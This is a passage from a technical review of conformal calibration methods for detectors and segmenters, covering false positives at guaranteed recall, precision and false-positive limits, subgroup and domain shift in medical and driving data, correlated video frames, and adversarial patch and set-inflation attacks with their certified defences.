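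The detector's training also contributes to the large number of false positives under the broad definition. The training data left out lesions that only one or two radiologists had marked, so these lesions may score low because of that gap as well as their faintness. A detector trained on all the marked lesions might find them with far fewer false positives, but the study didn't test one.

When so many true items have low scores, even a small increase in recall adds many false positives. Hulsman and colleagues also chose thresholds by the field's usual method, which finds 90% of all the nodules in the calibration scans and doesn't correct for sample size. Under the broadest definition, this gave 89.7% recall with 46.59 false positives per scan. Conformal risk control gave 90.7% recall with 118.35, about 72 more per scan for one more percentage point of recall. Part of the difference comes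 from the correction that the guarantee requires, which with about 138 calibration scans means that the mean calibration loss has to be below 9.35% to meet a 10% budget. For nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, the two methods had nearly the same number of false positives.

Averaging precision over scans can also make it look better than it is. On these scans, the average was 11% under the broadest definition, but only 1.7% of all the boxes were correct, or about two for every 118 false ones. The average gives a scan with two boxes as much weight as a scan with several hundred, so it understates how many false boxes a radiologist would have to examine.

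### Road scenes in bad weather and at night

Taylor and colleagues found only one earlier study of conformal object detection that reported false positives at the guaranteed recall, the one on lung nodules. Their own study adds the driving figures from the first section, 1.6 to 117 false positives per image for YOLOv8x under a 20% miss budget.

The lower figures come from DAWN, a set of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a separate threshold for each type of weather, the detector missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of the objects and produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false positives per image. The higher figures come from night scenes in BDD100K, a large set of driving images, where the detector produced between 43 and 117 false positives per image to meet the same limit on missed objects.

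Using one threshold for all conditions would have exceeded the budget in some of them. A single threshold for all of DAWN missed 25.1% of the objects in fog and exceeded the 20% budget there in 98% of the 200 random splits. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of the objects at night.

Even with a 20% budget for missed objects, there are 117 false positives per image, probably because the detector never proposed a matching box for between 11% and 18% of the objects. Like the fires that score zero, these objects use up most of the budget before the threshold has any effect. If the detector never finds 18% of the objects, only two percentage points of the budget are left for the other 82%, so it can miss only about one in 40 of the objects it could find. If it never finds 11%, it can miss about one in ten.

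Darkness alone may not explain the gap between the two collections. They contain different roads and cameras, and annotators may have labelled more small or distant objects in one than in the other. The counts also can't be compared with the fire alarm rates, because Taylor and colleagues count every false box, and one image can contain a hundred of them but can produce at most one false fire alarm.

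All these driving figures measure the false alarms caused by a fixed miss budget. Taylor and colleagues have also built the alternative described in the previous section, in which the user chooses λ. In one comparison with λ fixed, using a separate threshold for each type of weather gained nothing over using a single threshold, and the total loss from misses and false alarms differed by no more than about 3%.

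They have yet to add the miss guarantee to this system. They also plan to measure its recall and false alarms for λ from 1 to 100 and to repeat the tests with a smaller detector and lower image resolution. Until they do, it is unknown whether choosing boxes by estimated probability could meet the 20% budget at night with far fewer than 117 false positives per image.

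## Limiting false positives as well as misses

All the drawbacks measured so far come from fixing the miss rate and accepting whatever false positives follow. An engineer can limit false positives too, but precision is harder to guarantee than recall because it can rise or fall as the set grows.

### Why precision moves both ways

Suppose an image shows three objects and a detector returns five boxes. The table adds the boxes one at a time, starting with the most confident.

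| Boxes kept | Latest box | Recall | Precision | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 33% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | false | 33% | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | true | 67% | 67% | 1 |
| 4 | true | 100% | 75% | 1 |
| 5 | false | 100% | 60% | 2 |

Recall never falls from one row to the next, so once a list meets a recall target, every longer list meets it too. This isn't true of a 70% precision target, which lists of one and four boxes meet but lists of two, three and five don't. An engineer who lowers the threshold until precision first drops below 70% would keep one box and miss two objects, although four boxes would have met the target and found every object.

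Precision is undefined for an empty list because it is zero divided by zero. Most methods treat the list as having no false positives, so a detector that reports nothing meets any precision target, just as one that reports everything meets any recall target.

The number of false positives, shown in the last column, never falls as the list grows, so the mathematics used to limit misses can also be used to limit false positives.

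### Limiting the number of false positives

Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives*, reverse the usual guarantee. The user chooses a tolerable number of false positives, k, and the method finds as many true items as it can within that limit. The guarantee has two forms:

- In expectation, the average number of false positives per input is at most k.
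- With high probability, an input has more than k false positives with a probability of at most δ.

Both forms average over the calibration data as well as the new input, so δ is no longer the chance of an unlucky calibration set, as it was in the high-probability guarantees on recall.

For the limit in expectation, the method works as follows:

1. Train one model to estimate how likely each candidate is to be true. On separate data, train another to estimate how many false positives a whole set contains.
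2. For each calibration input, rank the candidates, keep the top B, and form nested sets from the top one, the top two and so on.
3. Score every set with the set model. For a given cut-off t, count the false positives in the largest set that scores below t.
4. Choose the highest t for which (total false positives in calibration + B) / (n + 1) ≤ k.
5. For a new input, return the largest set that scores below t.

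The extra B allows for the worst case, in which every candidate for the new input is false. With 199 calibration inputs, B = 100 and k = 5, the calibration inputs may have at most 900 false positives in total, or about 4.5 per input. For the high-probability form, the engineer instead counts the calibration inputs with at most k false positives, and with δ = 10% needs at least 180 of the 199. Both guarantees still hold if the set model is poor, but recall is lower.

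Fisch and colleagues tested the method on a search for drug candidates, in which each query specifies a combination of properties the molecules should have. A typical query had 100 candidates, of which 15 were suitable.

| Limit on average false positives | Measured average | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.98 | 36.1% |
| 15 | 14.99 | 59.9% |
| 25 | 24.99 | 73.2% |
| 35 | 34.99 | 82.5% |

For comparison, Fisch and colleagues ran a conformal method designed to include every suitable molecule with 90% probability. It reached 97.2% recall with an average of 63.6 false positives. When they set the false-positive limit in their own method to 63.6, it reached 97.0% recall, so it gave no better trade-off at that point. Its advantage is that the user can choose how many false positives to allow on average.

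The high-probability form costs additional recall. Allowing more than five false positives in only 10% of queries reduced recall from 36.1% to 31.6%.

The method does not guarantee a minimum recall. With k = 5, it missed almost two-thirds of the suitable molecules. A chemist may accept that, because one effective drug can be enough and every false positive means a failed laboratory test. Fisch and colleagues suggest setting k by dividing the budget for failed tests by the cost of each one. A car's detector can't accept missed pedestrians to keep false positives within a budget.

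#### A share with a fixed denominator

A polyp mask contains thousands of pixels, so a limit on the share of false pixels is more natural than a limit on their number. In *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, Mossina and Friedrich (2025) shrink a model's ordinary mask, for example by raising the threshold. They limit the number of remaining false pixels divided by the size of the original mask. Because that size is fixed, the share cannot rise as the mask shrinks. Dividing by the size of the shrunken mask would measure its precision, but the share could then rise as the mask shrinks.

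The method was calibrated on 250 images to keep the share of false positives at or below 1% in at least 90% of images. Only 16.5% of the original masks met the 1% limit, compared with 92.6% after calibration by threshold. This calibration also discarded about 40% of the correctly marked polyp pixels, which fell from 87.3% of the original mask's area to 52.5%.

The fixed denominator also weakens the guarantee. For an original mask of 1,000 pixels, a 1% limit permits ten false positives. If the mask shrinks to those ten pixels, the limit still holds but precision is zero. Mossina and Friedrich show an example in which the remaining region contained only false positives.

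### Testing thresholds for precision and recall

Learn then Test can bound precision itself. A threshold passes if the calibration data reject the hypothesis that its mean precision is below the precision target. To guarantee recall as well, an engineer tests a second hypothesis, that mean recall is below the recall target, and passes the threshold only if the data reject both.

The extra test requires no further correction. If a threshold misses either target, at least one of its two hypotheses is true. The probability of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis is no more than the allowed level, so the probability of rejecting both is also within that level.

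Suppose the targets are 90% recall and 50% precision, with δ = 10%, three candidate thresholds and 1,000 calibration images. The Bonferroni correction allows each threshold an error probability of 3.3%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, mean recall and mean precision on the calibration images must each exceed their target by at least 4.1 percentage points. The figures in the table are invented.

| Threshold | Mean recall | Mean precision | Result |
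|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 48% | fails on precision |
| 0.4 | 95% | 56% | passes |
| 0.6 | 92% | 68% | fails on recall |

The threshold of 0.6 meets both targets on the calibration images, but its recall of 92% is too close to the 90% target to rule out luck. With only 200 images, the margin would be 9.2 points, so recall would have to reach 99.2% and no threshold would pass.

Fixed sequence testing stops at the first failure, so the choice of starting threshold matters. Low thresholds miss the precision target and high ones miss the recall target, so the thresholds that meet both lie in the middle. A sequence that starts at either end may stop immediately. The engineer can use separate data to find the most promising threshold and start there.

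#### Counting follicles in mouse ovaries

*Efficient Precision Control in Object Detection Models* (Blot, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues, 2025) applies Learn then Test to images of mouse ovaries. Biologists count follicles, the structures that contain the egg cells, to study fertility, and checking a detector's false positives by hand takes time. The researchers had 643 slices from 92 mice. They trained two detectors, EfficientDet and YOLOv8, on 503 slices, calibrated them on 35 others and tested them on 35 more, with about 12 labelled follicles per slice. The target was a mean precision of 40%, with δ = 0.1%.

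The usual practice is to choose the threshold that gives 40% precision on the calibration slices. Over 100 random splits, almost half of the thresholds chosen this way gave less than 40% precision on the test slices. Learn then Test met the target reliably, but it raised the threshold from 0.57 to 0.70 for EfficientDet and from 0.41 to 0.70 for YOLOv8, and recall dropped sharply.

Much of that drop comes from using a small calibration set with a very strict δ. With 35 calibration slices and δ = 0.1%, a threshold passes the researchers' test only if its mean precision on those slices is at least about 71%. With δ = 10%, about 57% would be enough.

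To recover some recall, Blot and colleagues added another criterion for keeping a box. One version uses the box's depth inside the ovary, since follicles lie mainly near the edge. The other uses a separate network that predicts whether the box contains a follicle. They tested pairs of settings and, among those that passed, chose the pair with the highest recall on the calibration data. With the extra network, the confidence threshold could fall to 0.53 for EfficientDet and 0.46 for YOLOv8. Adding a criterion gave higher recall than either Learn then Test with a single threshold or the usual practice.

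The study guarantees only precision, however. The search maximizes recall but sets no lower limit on it. Guaranteeing a mean recall of 80% with the same test and δ would have required about 99.5% recall on the 35 calibration slices.

### The simple rule with a safety margin

An engineer can also use the simpler rule of conformal risk control for precision by aiming below the limit, as described earlier. The two 2026 papers on such losses give very different margins for how far below it to aim.

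Aldirawi and colleagues give a formula for the margin, valid for any bounded loss, provided the calibration examples are independent and the last threshold on the list is within the limit. For 100 thresholds and 1,000 images, the margin is 5.6 percentage points, so an engineer who wants to keep the mean share of false boxes below 40% would aim for 34.4%. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the rule's worst-case excess over the limit shrinks no faster than this margin as the data grow, so a better proof could not remove the need for a margin.

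Angelopoulos instead estimates the margin by resampling the calibration data. With 500 calibration images, the estimated margin for the share of false pixels in polyp masks was 0.007 percentage points. The general formula gives a margin of about 8 percentage points for 500 images and 100 thresholds.

The general formula has to cover losses that jump erratically from one threshold to the next, whereas the average precision of polyp masks changes smoothly. An engineer whose curve is similarly smooth can probably use the simple rule almost unchanged. But the tiny margin is estimated by resampling, and Angelopoulos leaves to future work a proof that the resampling is reliable.

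### When no threshold passes

Neither reporting everything nor reporting nothing helps an engineer who needs both recall and precision.

The fire alarm results show how easily this can happen. Suppose an operator wants 95% recall and 10% precision, and one image in 1,000 shows a fire. The false alarm rate would have to be below 0.9%, but for YOLOv8n with the max rule it was 2.3% at that recall, so no threshold meets both targets. On the D-Fire test images, where fires are far more common, the threshold that gives 95% recall has a precision of about 98%. Calibrating on those images would certify a joint target that the camera could not meet in use.

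If the calibration averages at some threshold exceed both targets but not by enough to pass, more calibration data may be enough. If no threshold has averages above both targets, the engineer needs a better detector, an additional criterion like the one in the follicle study, or looser targets, which at this stage would require new calibration data.

Some methods return empty sets when the target is impossible to meet. The method of Fisch and colleagues does this for every input if B is greater than k(n + 1), because the worst case for the new input then exceeds the limit by itself. With 199 calibration inputs and B = 100, this happens for any k below 0.5. Limits on the false share can force empty sets even more easily. If the only true item is ranked tenth, any set that includes it is at least 90% false, which is one reason Fisch and colleagues limit the number of false positives instead.

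An empty set produced this way means that the system found no answer within its limits, not that the scene is empty. The two cases look the same in the output unless the system marks abstentions separately.

#### Referring cases to a person

A system can also abstain. In selective classification, it answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and the guarantee limits the error rate among the cases it answers. Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a target accuracy of 90% and 1,000 calibration images. Accuracy was just under the target with the simple rule and slightly above it with an estimated margin of 0.6 percentage points.

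The guarantee doesn't cover the unanswered cases, and what happens to them can matter more than the guarantee. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a tumour. The system classifies 800 scans, 60 of which show tumours, and detects 57 of those 60. It refers the other 200 scans to a doctor, including the remaining 40 that show tumours.

- Recall on the scans that the system decides is 57/60, or 95%.
- If nobody reads the referred scans, overall recall is 57%.
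- If the doctor finds 36 of the 40 tumours among them, overall recall is 93%.

The doctor also reads 160 healthy scans that the system couldn't clear. They take up time just as false positives do, but they don't appear in the system's false positive count.

### Fewer false positives at the same recall

Other methods keep the recall guarantee and try to reduce the false positives that come with it. They set no limit on them.

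#### Training through the calibration step

Conformal risk training, the method of Yeh and colleagues, splits each batch of training images in half. It uses one half to set the threshold that meets the miss budget and the other half to measure the false positives at that threshold. It then adjusts the model to reduce those false positives.

To make this adjustment, the training program has to compute how the threshold changes when the model changes. This is simple for missed pixels, because the threshold always equals the score of one particular polyp pixel and so changes exactly as that score does. After training, the engineer calibrates again on fresh data, so the usual guarantee applies.

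Yeh and colleagues tested the method on polyp images with PraNet, a published segmentation model. The table gives the share of healthy pixels that the model wrongly marked.

| Miss budget | Calibration only | Conformal risk training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 46.5% |
| 5% | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| 10% | 25.6% | 15.2% |

The reported average reduction is 23–42%, although it is 27–45% when calculated from the mean rates in the table. Ordinary further training on the same images brought no clear improvement. The improved model still marked almost half of the healthy pixels at a 1% budget.

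The method also made the model's probabilities less accurate. Cross-entropy, a standard measure of their error, rose from 2.8 to between 5.8 and 11.9. The cost rule needs accurate probabilities, so an engineer would probably have to correct these before applying it.

#### A threshold for each image

*Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) calculates a separate threshold for each image from its visual features, to reduce the extra false positives that a single threshold produces in easy images.

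They train a network to predict the highest threshold at which an image would stay within the miss budget. They then discard the network's final layer and keep the 1,024 numbers that feed into it as a description of the image. Calibration chooses weights for these numbers, and their weighted sum gives the threshold for a new image. With suitable settings, the guarantee holds approximately for many mixtures of easy and difficult images, as well as the original.

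With a 10% miss budget on polyp images, mean recall over 100 random splits was 90.6%. Mean precision rose to 45.7%, from 39.5% with a single threshold. A precision of 39.5% means about 1.5 false pixels for every true one, and 45.7% means about 1.2. On fire images, precision rose from 36.3% to 40.3%, with a mean recall of 89.8%.

Making recall more even across images needn't reduce false positives. Raising recall on a very difficult image can add many false pixels, so accepting more misses there may be the way to meet a limit on the average miss rate with the fewest false positives. Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, found that with a single threshold and a 10% limit, recall on individual polyp images differed from 90% by an average of 15.7 percentage points. Their method groups images by the total probability that the model assigns to polyp pixels and calibrates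 each group separately. This reduced the average difference to 10.1 points, but they don't report precision.

### What each method fixes

A user who needs firm limits on both misses and false positives has to test for both, and may find that no threshold passes. The other methods leave at least one quantity uncontrolled, which the user then has to measure.

| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
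|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control for misses | mean miss rate | false positives |
| Conformal risk training | mean miss rate | false positives, though training reduces them |
| Thresholds based on image features | mean miss rate, approximately also for different mixtures of images | false positives |
| Limit on false positives in expectation | mean number of false positives per input | recall, and the number on any one input |
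| Limit on false positives with high probability | how often an input has more than k | recall, and the number when the limit is exceeded |
| Shrunken masks | how often false pixels exceed a set share of the original mask | recall, and the precision of the shrunken mask |
| Learn then Test for precision | mean precision, with probability 1 − δ | recall |
| Learn then Test for both | mean precision and mean recall, with probability 1 − δ | whether any threshold passes |
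| Selective classification | error rate among answered cases | the number of referred cases, and the errors made on them |

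## Where the guarantee fails: subgroups, changed conditions and attacks

A calibrated threshold limits the average miss rate over cases that resemble the calibration data, but some groups can have a much higher miss rate. The limit no longer applies when new cases differ from the calibration data, whether because conditions have changed or an attacker has altered the input.

### Groups below the average

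Suppose a detector has a 5% miss budget, and 90% of the true objects appear in daylight, where it misses 2% of them. It can then miss 32% of the objects at night and still meet its budget, since 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. In general, with a miss budget of α, a group that makes up a share g of the true items can have a miss rate as high as α/g, just as a rare class can under marginal coverage.

Engineers can prevent this by calibrating a separate threshold on each group's positive cases, but each group then needs enough of them. If at most 5% of positives may be missed, a guarantee that holds on average needs 19 positive cases per group, and one that holds with 95% probability needs 59, or 708 across twelve groups. Each threshold still has up to a 5% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one of the twelve is too high can reach 46% if the groups are independent. Splitting that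 5% chance among the twelve thresholds keeps the overall chance within 5%, but raises the requirement to 107 cases per group.

Rare groups take a lot of labeling. If a group makes up 2% of the positive cases, an engineer has to label about 2,950 positive cases to find 59 from that group. The number of groups also grows quickly, since four kinds of weather, two light levels and ten object classes make 80 combinations.

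The system must also identify which group a new case belongs to. For example, a car has to detect fog before it can use the fog threshold. If the system can't identify the group, the safe choice is the lowest threshold of any group, which protects all of them but adds false positives in the easy ones.

*Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer, 2026) compares one shared threshold with a separate threshold for each organ on abdominal CT scans. A neural network scores every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) for each of 12 organs, and the loss is the share of an organ's voxels the system misses. The shared threshold was too high for the hard organs, so five or six of the 12 exceeded the loss budget, and it was lower than necessary for the easy ones. With separate thresholds, each organ stayed within its budget in at least 19 of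 20 random splits.

### The worst class in an unseen domain

Calibrating by group protects only the groups in the calibration data, but a diagnostic system has to work for patients it has never seen. Tsibulsky and colleagues treat each patient, region or camera site as a "domain" and assume that new domains come from the same population as the training ones. They judge a set-valued predictor h in a domain e by its worst label:

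loss(h, e) = the largest value, over all labels y, of P(y is not in h(X), given that Y = y), computed within domain e.

A domain counts as a failure if this loss reaches a limit, such as 10%. The aim is to make failures as rare as possible among new domains while keeping the sets small. High recall for one patient can't make up for low recall for another, although the loss still averages over each patient's images.

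Success in every training domain does not by itself guarantee success in new ones. Tsibulsky and colleagues prove this for linear predictors with two or more input features. If domains can differ in any way, there are collections of any size in which every pattern of success and failure is possible, so the domains already seen place no limit on how many new ones will fail.

They obtain a positive result by restricting how domains can differ. For each label, the inputs must follow a bell-shaped distribution that has the same shape in every domain, up to a scale factor, although its centre can move. With K labels and d features, it is then enough to train on a number of domains of the order of

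K² × (d + log(K/δ)) / ε².

A linear predictor that meets the recall target in all of these domains will, with probability at least 1 − δ, miss it in at most a fraction ε of new ones. For two labels, ten features, δ = 5% and ε = 10%, the formula gives about 5,500 domains, ignoring constant factors. One of the researchers' data sets has 43 patients, so for now the evidence has to come from experiments.

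These experiments used WILDS, a group of data sets for testing models on new domains, and aimed for 90% recall for every label. The table gives the share of unseen domains that met the target, with the typical set size in brackets.

| Method | Tumour images (2 labels, by patient) | Satellite images (3 labels, by region and year) | Wildlife photographs (3 labels, by camera site) |
|---|---|---|---|
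| Ordinary classifier | 63% (1.00) | 8% (1.00) | 71% (1.00) |
| Calibrated for average recall over domains | 33% (1.24) | 23% (1.10) | 73% (1.14) |
| Lowest threshold of any training domain | 93% (1.79) | 43% (1.17) | 86% (2.00) |
| SET-COVER | 71% (1.05) | 72% (1.10) | 82% (1.01) |

Calibrating for 90% recall on average left two-thirds of the new patients below 90% for at least one label. Using the lowest threshold cut that share to 7%, but the typical patient's prediction sets averaged 1.79 labels, so at least 79% of that patient's images received both labels, which is close to returning both every time.

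SET-COVER, the researchers' own method, trains the network itself to keep sets small and increases the penalty on any label whose recall is too low in a training domain. Its sets were hardly larger than single predictions, but it missed the target in 18% to 29% of the new domains. All these results cover only common classes, because the researchers left out labels with fewer than 100 images in a domain and used only the three most common classes of satellite and wildlife images.

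### When conditions change

New conditions can lower the scores of true items while the threshold stays the same. In the model with two normal curves, a threshold set for a 5% miss budget misses 13% of true items if their scores fall by half a standard deviation, and 26% if they fall by a whole one. With a 1% budget, the miss rates for the same two shifts are 3.4% and 9.2%. The stricter budget still gives fewer misses, but its miss rate grows by a larger factor.

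New kinds of object can also appear. If a share ε of the positive cases are of kinds absent from the calibration data, the miss rate can reach (1 − ε)α + ε, which is 14.5% when the allowed miss rate α is 5% and ε is 10%. Measuring ε requires labelled data from the new conditions.

#### From one collection of scans to another

To test how well their organ thresholds transferred, Adhikary and colleagues calibrated them on 236 scans from AMOS, a public research collection, with a 10% budget and 90% confidence. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to 163 scans from RAOS, whose patients had cancer or had lost part or all of an organ to surgery. The table shows results for nine of the 12 organs.

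| Organ | Threshold | Miss rate on AMOS | Miss rate on RAOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.892 | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| Stomach | 0.282 | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| Bladder | 0.277 | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Spleen | 0.861 | 6.4% | 10.5% |
| Right kidney | 0.741 | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| Pancreas | 0.107 | 6.3% | 15.2% |
| Gallbladder | 0.051 | 6.3% | 16.1% |
| Duodenum | 0.024 | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Left adrenal gland | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

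On RAOS, the miss rate exceeded the budget for seven of the 12 organs. Both adrenal glands stayed within it only because their threshold of zero marked every voxel in the scan. Only the liver, stomach and bladder had both a useful threshold and a miss rate below 10%.

The data don't support surgery as the explanation. The average miss rate was 11.1% for the cancer patients, 11.1% after partial removal of an organ and 12.2% after full removal. The patient's sex and the use of contrast dye also made little difference. The collections may differ in scanners or scanning protocols, but the researchers lacked the records to check. A hospital that tested only for the effects of surgery would have found almost none and could have wrongly concluded that the thresholds were safe to use.

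Counting exceeded budgets can also mislead. When the researchers calibrated on only 59 AMOS scans, the typical number of organs over budget on RAOS fell from seven to two with a 10% budget and from six to zero with a 5% budget. Less calibration data widens the safety margin, which lowers the thresholds. At the 5% budget, the number of organs with a threshold that marked everything rose from three to eight. An audit of transferred thresholds therefore has to report false positives too, because otherwise the least useful system may appear safest.

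The guarantee also covers only organs that are present. The gallbladder was absent in 40 of the RAOS scans, and the miss rate doesn't measure whether the system marked one anyway.

#### What local recalibration costs

A hospital can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on its own labelled scans. Adhikary and colleagues estimated how many scans it would need to find a threshold that kept the miss rate within budget on other local scans and had a voxel precision of at least 50%. The table gives their estimates for the six easiest organs: the liver, spleen, stomach, bladder and both kidneys.

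| Method | Guarantee | Scans for a 10% budget | Scans for a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound | with 90% probability | 25 | 50–80 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus bound | with 90% probability | 30–40 | 60–100, but never enough for the right kidney |
| Conformal risk control | on average | 10–15 | 25 |

The Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound needs fewer scans because it accounts for how much the losses vary, and they vary little for these organs. With 25 scans, it gave a precision of 62% to 90%. With the same network and scans, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound gave 39% for the liver and at most 1% for the other five organs.

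Conformal risk control needs the fewest scans, but its guarantee is weaker. With 25 scans, it kept the mean miss rate below 10%. For the worst organ, however, the miss rate exceeded 10% in 17.4% of patients, and in a few the system missed nearly the whole organ. Under the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, the miss rate exceeded 10% in at most 1% of patients.

More data helped only some of the harder organs. The pancreas needed about 40 scans to reach 50% precision, and the oesophagus needed about 80. The gallbladder, the duodenum and the two adrenal glands did not reach it even with 100 scans. The hospital could still guarantee recall for these four, but only by marking far too much, so the researchers suggest manual review for the harder organs.

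These figures are probably optimistic, because all the local scans came from one site. A hospital with several sites or a new scanner might need more. Other methods avoid new labels by giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new inputs. They require the link between image and label to be the same in both places, which Adhikary and colleagues could not assume.

### Why video frames are not independent chances

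As a car approaches a pedestrian, its camera takes many pictures of the same dark coat in the same shadow, so the detector's misses are not independent. A detector with a 10% miss rate per frame can therefore miss the pedestrian in five frames in a row more often than the once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵ = 0.00001) expected if misses were independent.

Suppose instead that 5% of pedestrians are hard to see, and the detector misses them in 90% of frames and the others in 5.8%, which keeps the overall miss rate at 10%. The chance of missing a pedestrian in all five frames is then about 0.05 × 0.9⁵, or 3%, roughly 3,000 times the first estimate. In the extreme case, the detector misses the same 10% of pedestrians in every frame, and extra frames don't help.

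Similar frames also make a calibration set look larger than it is. If 1,000 frames come from 20 drives with 50 frames each, and the correlation between misses within a drive is 0.5, they provide about as much information on the mean miss rate as

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 39

independent frames. An engineer who counts frames believes there is ample data, when there are fewer than the 59 independent cases needed for a high-probability guarantee with a 5% budget.

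Splitting the frames at random into calibration and test sets hides the problem, because nearly identical frames end up in both. The measured miss rate then looks reliable for those 20 drives, but the car will be used on other drives.

One solution is to treat related observations as a single case. Adhikary and colleagues do this with CT scans, counting each patient once however many voxels the scan contains. For a car, a case could be one whole approach to a pedestrian, counted as a miss if the detector hasn't found the pedestrian by the time the car has to brake. The engineer then needs 59 separate approaches, preferably from different drives, and the guarantee applies to approaches instead of frames.

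### Attacks that hide objects

Attackers can choose inputs that the system handles badly, and these need not resemble the calibration data. In a hiding attack, a printed patch with a specially designed pattern makes a detector miss an object, whether the patch is on the object or elsewhere in the scene. A miss budget calibrated on ordinary images doesn't limit how often these attacks succeed.

Two defences from 2021 and 2022 offer a different kind of proof. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs a second network alongside an ordinary detector. This network estimates only where in the image there is some object, and its design limits how much of its output a small patch can affect. If it finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert. For some objects, Xiang and Mittal can prove that the system will either detect at least part of the object or raise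 an alert, whatever pattern the attacker puts on the patch.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) instead runs the detector on many partly covered copies of the image. It divides the image along 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and covers each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 copies. Some copies hide the whole patch, so the attacker has no influence on them, and the detector can often still find the object from the part that remains visible. The system then removes duplicate boxes and merges the rest.

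Protection is measured by certified recall, the share of labelled objects for which the proof succeeds. To certify an object, a program checks every permitted position of the patch, looking for a copy of the image in which the patch is covered and the object still gets a good enough box to survive the merging step. If there is such a copy for every position, no pattern on the patch can make the detector miss that object.

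The table compares the two defences, both using the same detector, against one square patch covering 1% of the image. Without an attack, the detector finds 80% of the objects in the VOC photographs and 60% in COCO. For DetectorGuard, an alert counts as success.

| Position of the patch | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, COCO | DetectorGuard, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 61.9% | 32.7% | 44.6% | 13.7% |
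| Close to the object | 49.8% | 25.1% | 31.8% | 8.0% |
| On the object | 21.5% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 3.0% |

Both defences leave most objects without a proof when the patch is on the object itself. With ObjectSeeker on VOC, more than 58% of objects have no proof, although the detector finds all of these when there is no attack. An attacker may not be able to hide them all, but there is no proof that it can't.

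An object also counts as found in these tests if a box overlaps it at all, so a box around a pedestrian's foot is enough. DetectorGuard doesn't protect the class label. A version of ObjectSeeker does, but with certified recall about three percentage points lower. Both focus on a single patch. When Xiang and colleagues tried two patches of half the size on 200 VOC images, certified recall with patches on the object was about 5%.

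The protection can cause errors even when nobody attacks. DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 5.2% of unattacked VOC images and 2.4% of unattacked COCO images with this detector. ObjectSeeker raises no alerts, but the boxes from the covered copies can be false positives. Accepting less confident boxes from these copies raises certified recall but lowers precision, just as lowering a confidence threshold raises ordinary recall but lowers precision.

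Unlike a calibrated guarantee, certified recall rests on a proof for each certified object in the test set. But the proportion of new objects that could be certified is only an estimate, and it can change with the scene just as ordinary recall can.

### Attacks that add false items

An attacker can also leave the true objects visible and add false ones by spoofing a sensor, which means feeding it signals that make it register an obstacle on an empty road. No true object is missing, so a recall-only guarantee still holds. But in the earlier example of the three-lane motorway, a false obstacle in each lane would leave the planner with no safe action, and the car might brake unnecessarily.

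Defences against hiding attacks don't address attempts to cause false positives, and may make them easier. ObjectSeeker adds boxes that appear only in copies of the image with parts covered, so a pattern could put a phantom object in the output by producing it in just a few of those copies. With DetectorGuard, an attacker could try to provoke false alerts until people ignore them or turn the system off. Neither method's proof limits these false positives.

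An attacker can make prediction sets too large to be useful. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images with 10 and 100 classes. The attack changes each image in ways people can't see. The table gives the average set size at a 90% coverage target for four networks, each trained with a different defence against altered images.

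| Training defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.50 | 32.9 | 39.2 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 4.02 | 8.8 | 32.3 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.40 | 8.7 | 35.4 |
| OPSA-AT (the researchers' own) | 1.24 | 3.11 | 8.4 | 32.1 |

Coverage stayed between 89.1% and 90.5% under attack, so someone who monitored only coverage would have noticed nothing. But three of the networks produced sets 2.5 to 4.2 times their normal size. On CIFAR-100, the average set under attack contained about 31 wrong labels even with the best defence. The PGD network's sets grew least, but they were already large without an attack.

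Coverage held because the researchers had attacked the calibration images as well. This gave the true labels low scores during calibration too, which lowered the threshold and let in more wrong labels. If they had calibrated on unaltered images, the threshold would have stayed higher and the attack could have caused misses instead.

### Keeping coverage under small changes

Robust conformal prediction aims to keep the coverage guarantee when an attacker alters the input by no more than a fixed distance r. The usual approach has three steps:

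1. Calibrate the threshold on unaltered images as usual.
2. For each label of a new image, compute an upper bound on the score that the label could have on any image within distance r.
3. Include the label if this bound reaches the threshold.

The guarantee holds because the original image is within distance r of the altered one, so the bound for the true label is at least as high as that label's score on the original. The robust method therefore includes the true label on the altered image whenever the ordinary method would have included it on the original. It also applies the bound to false labels, so it includes more of them and the sets grow.

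The bounds are hard to compute for most networks. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses networks whose output can change by at most a known multiple of the change in the input. For example, if a change of size r can alter a score by at most 0.1, lowering the threshold by 0.1 is enough to preserve the guarantee.

They tested this on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with a 90% coverage target and a very small distance of 0.02. The sets contained 111 labels on average and included the true label 97.4% of the time. A competing method returned all 1,000 labels for every image and took about 660 times as long.

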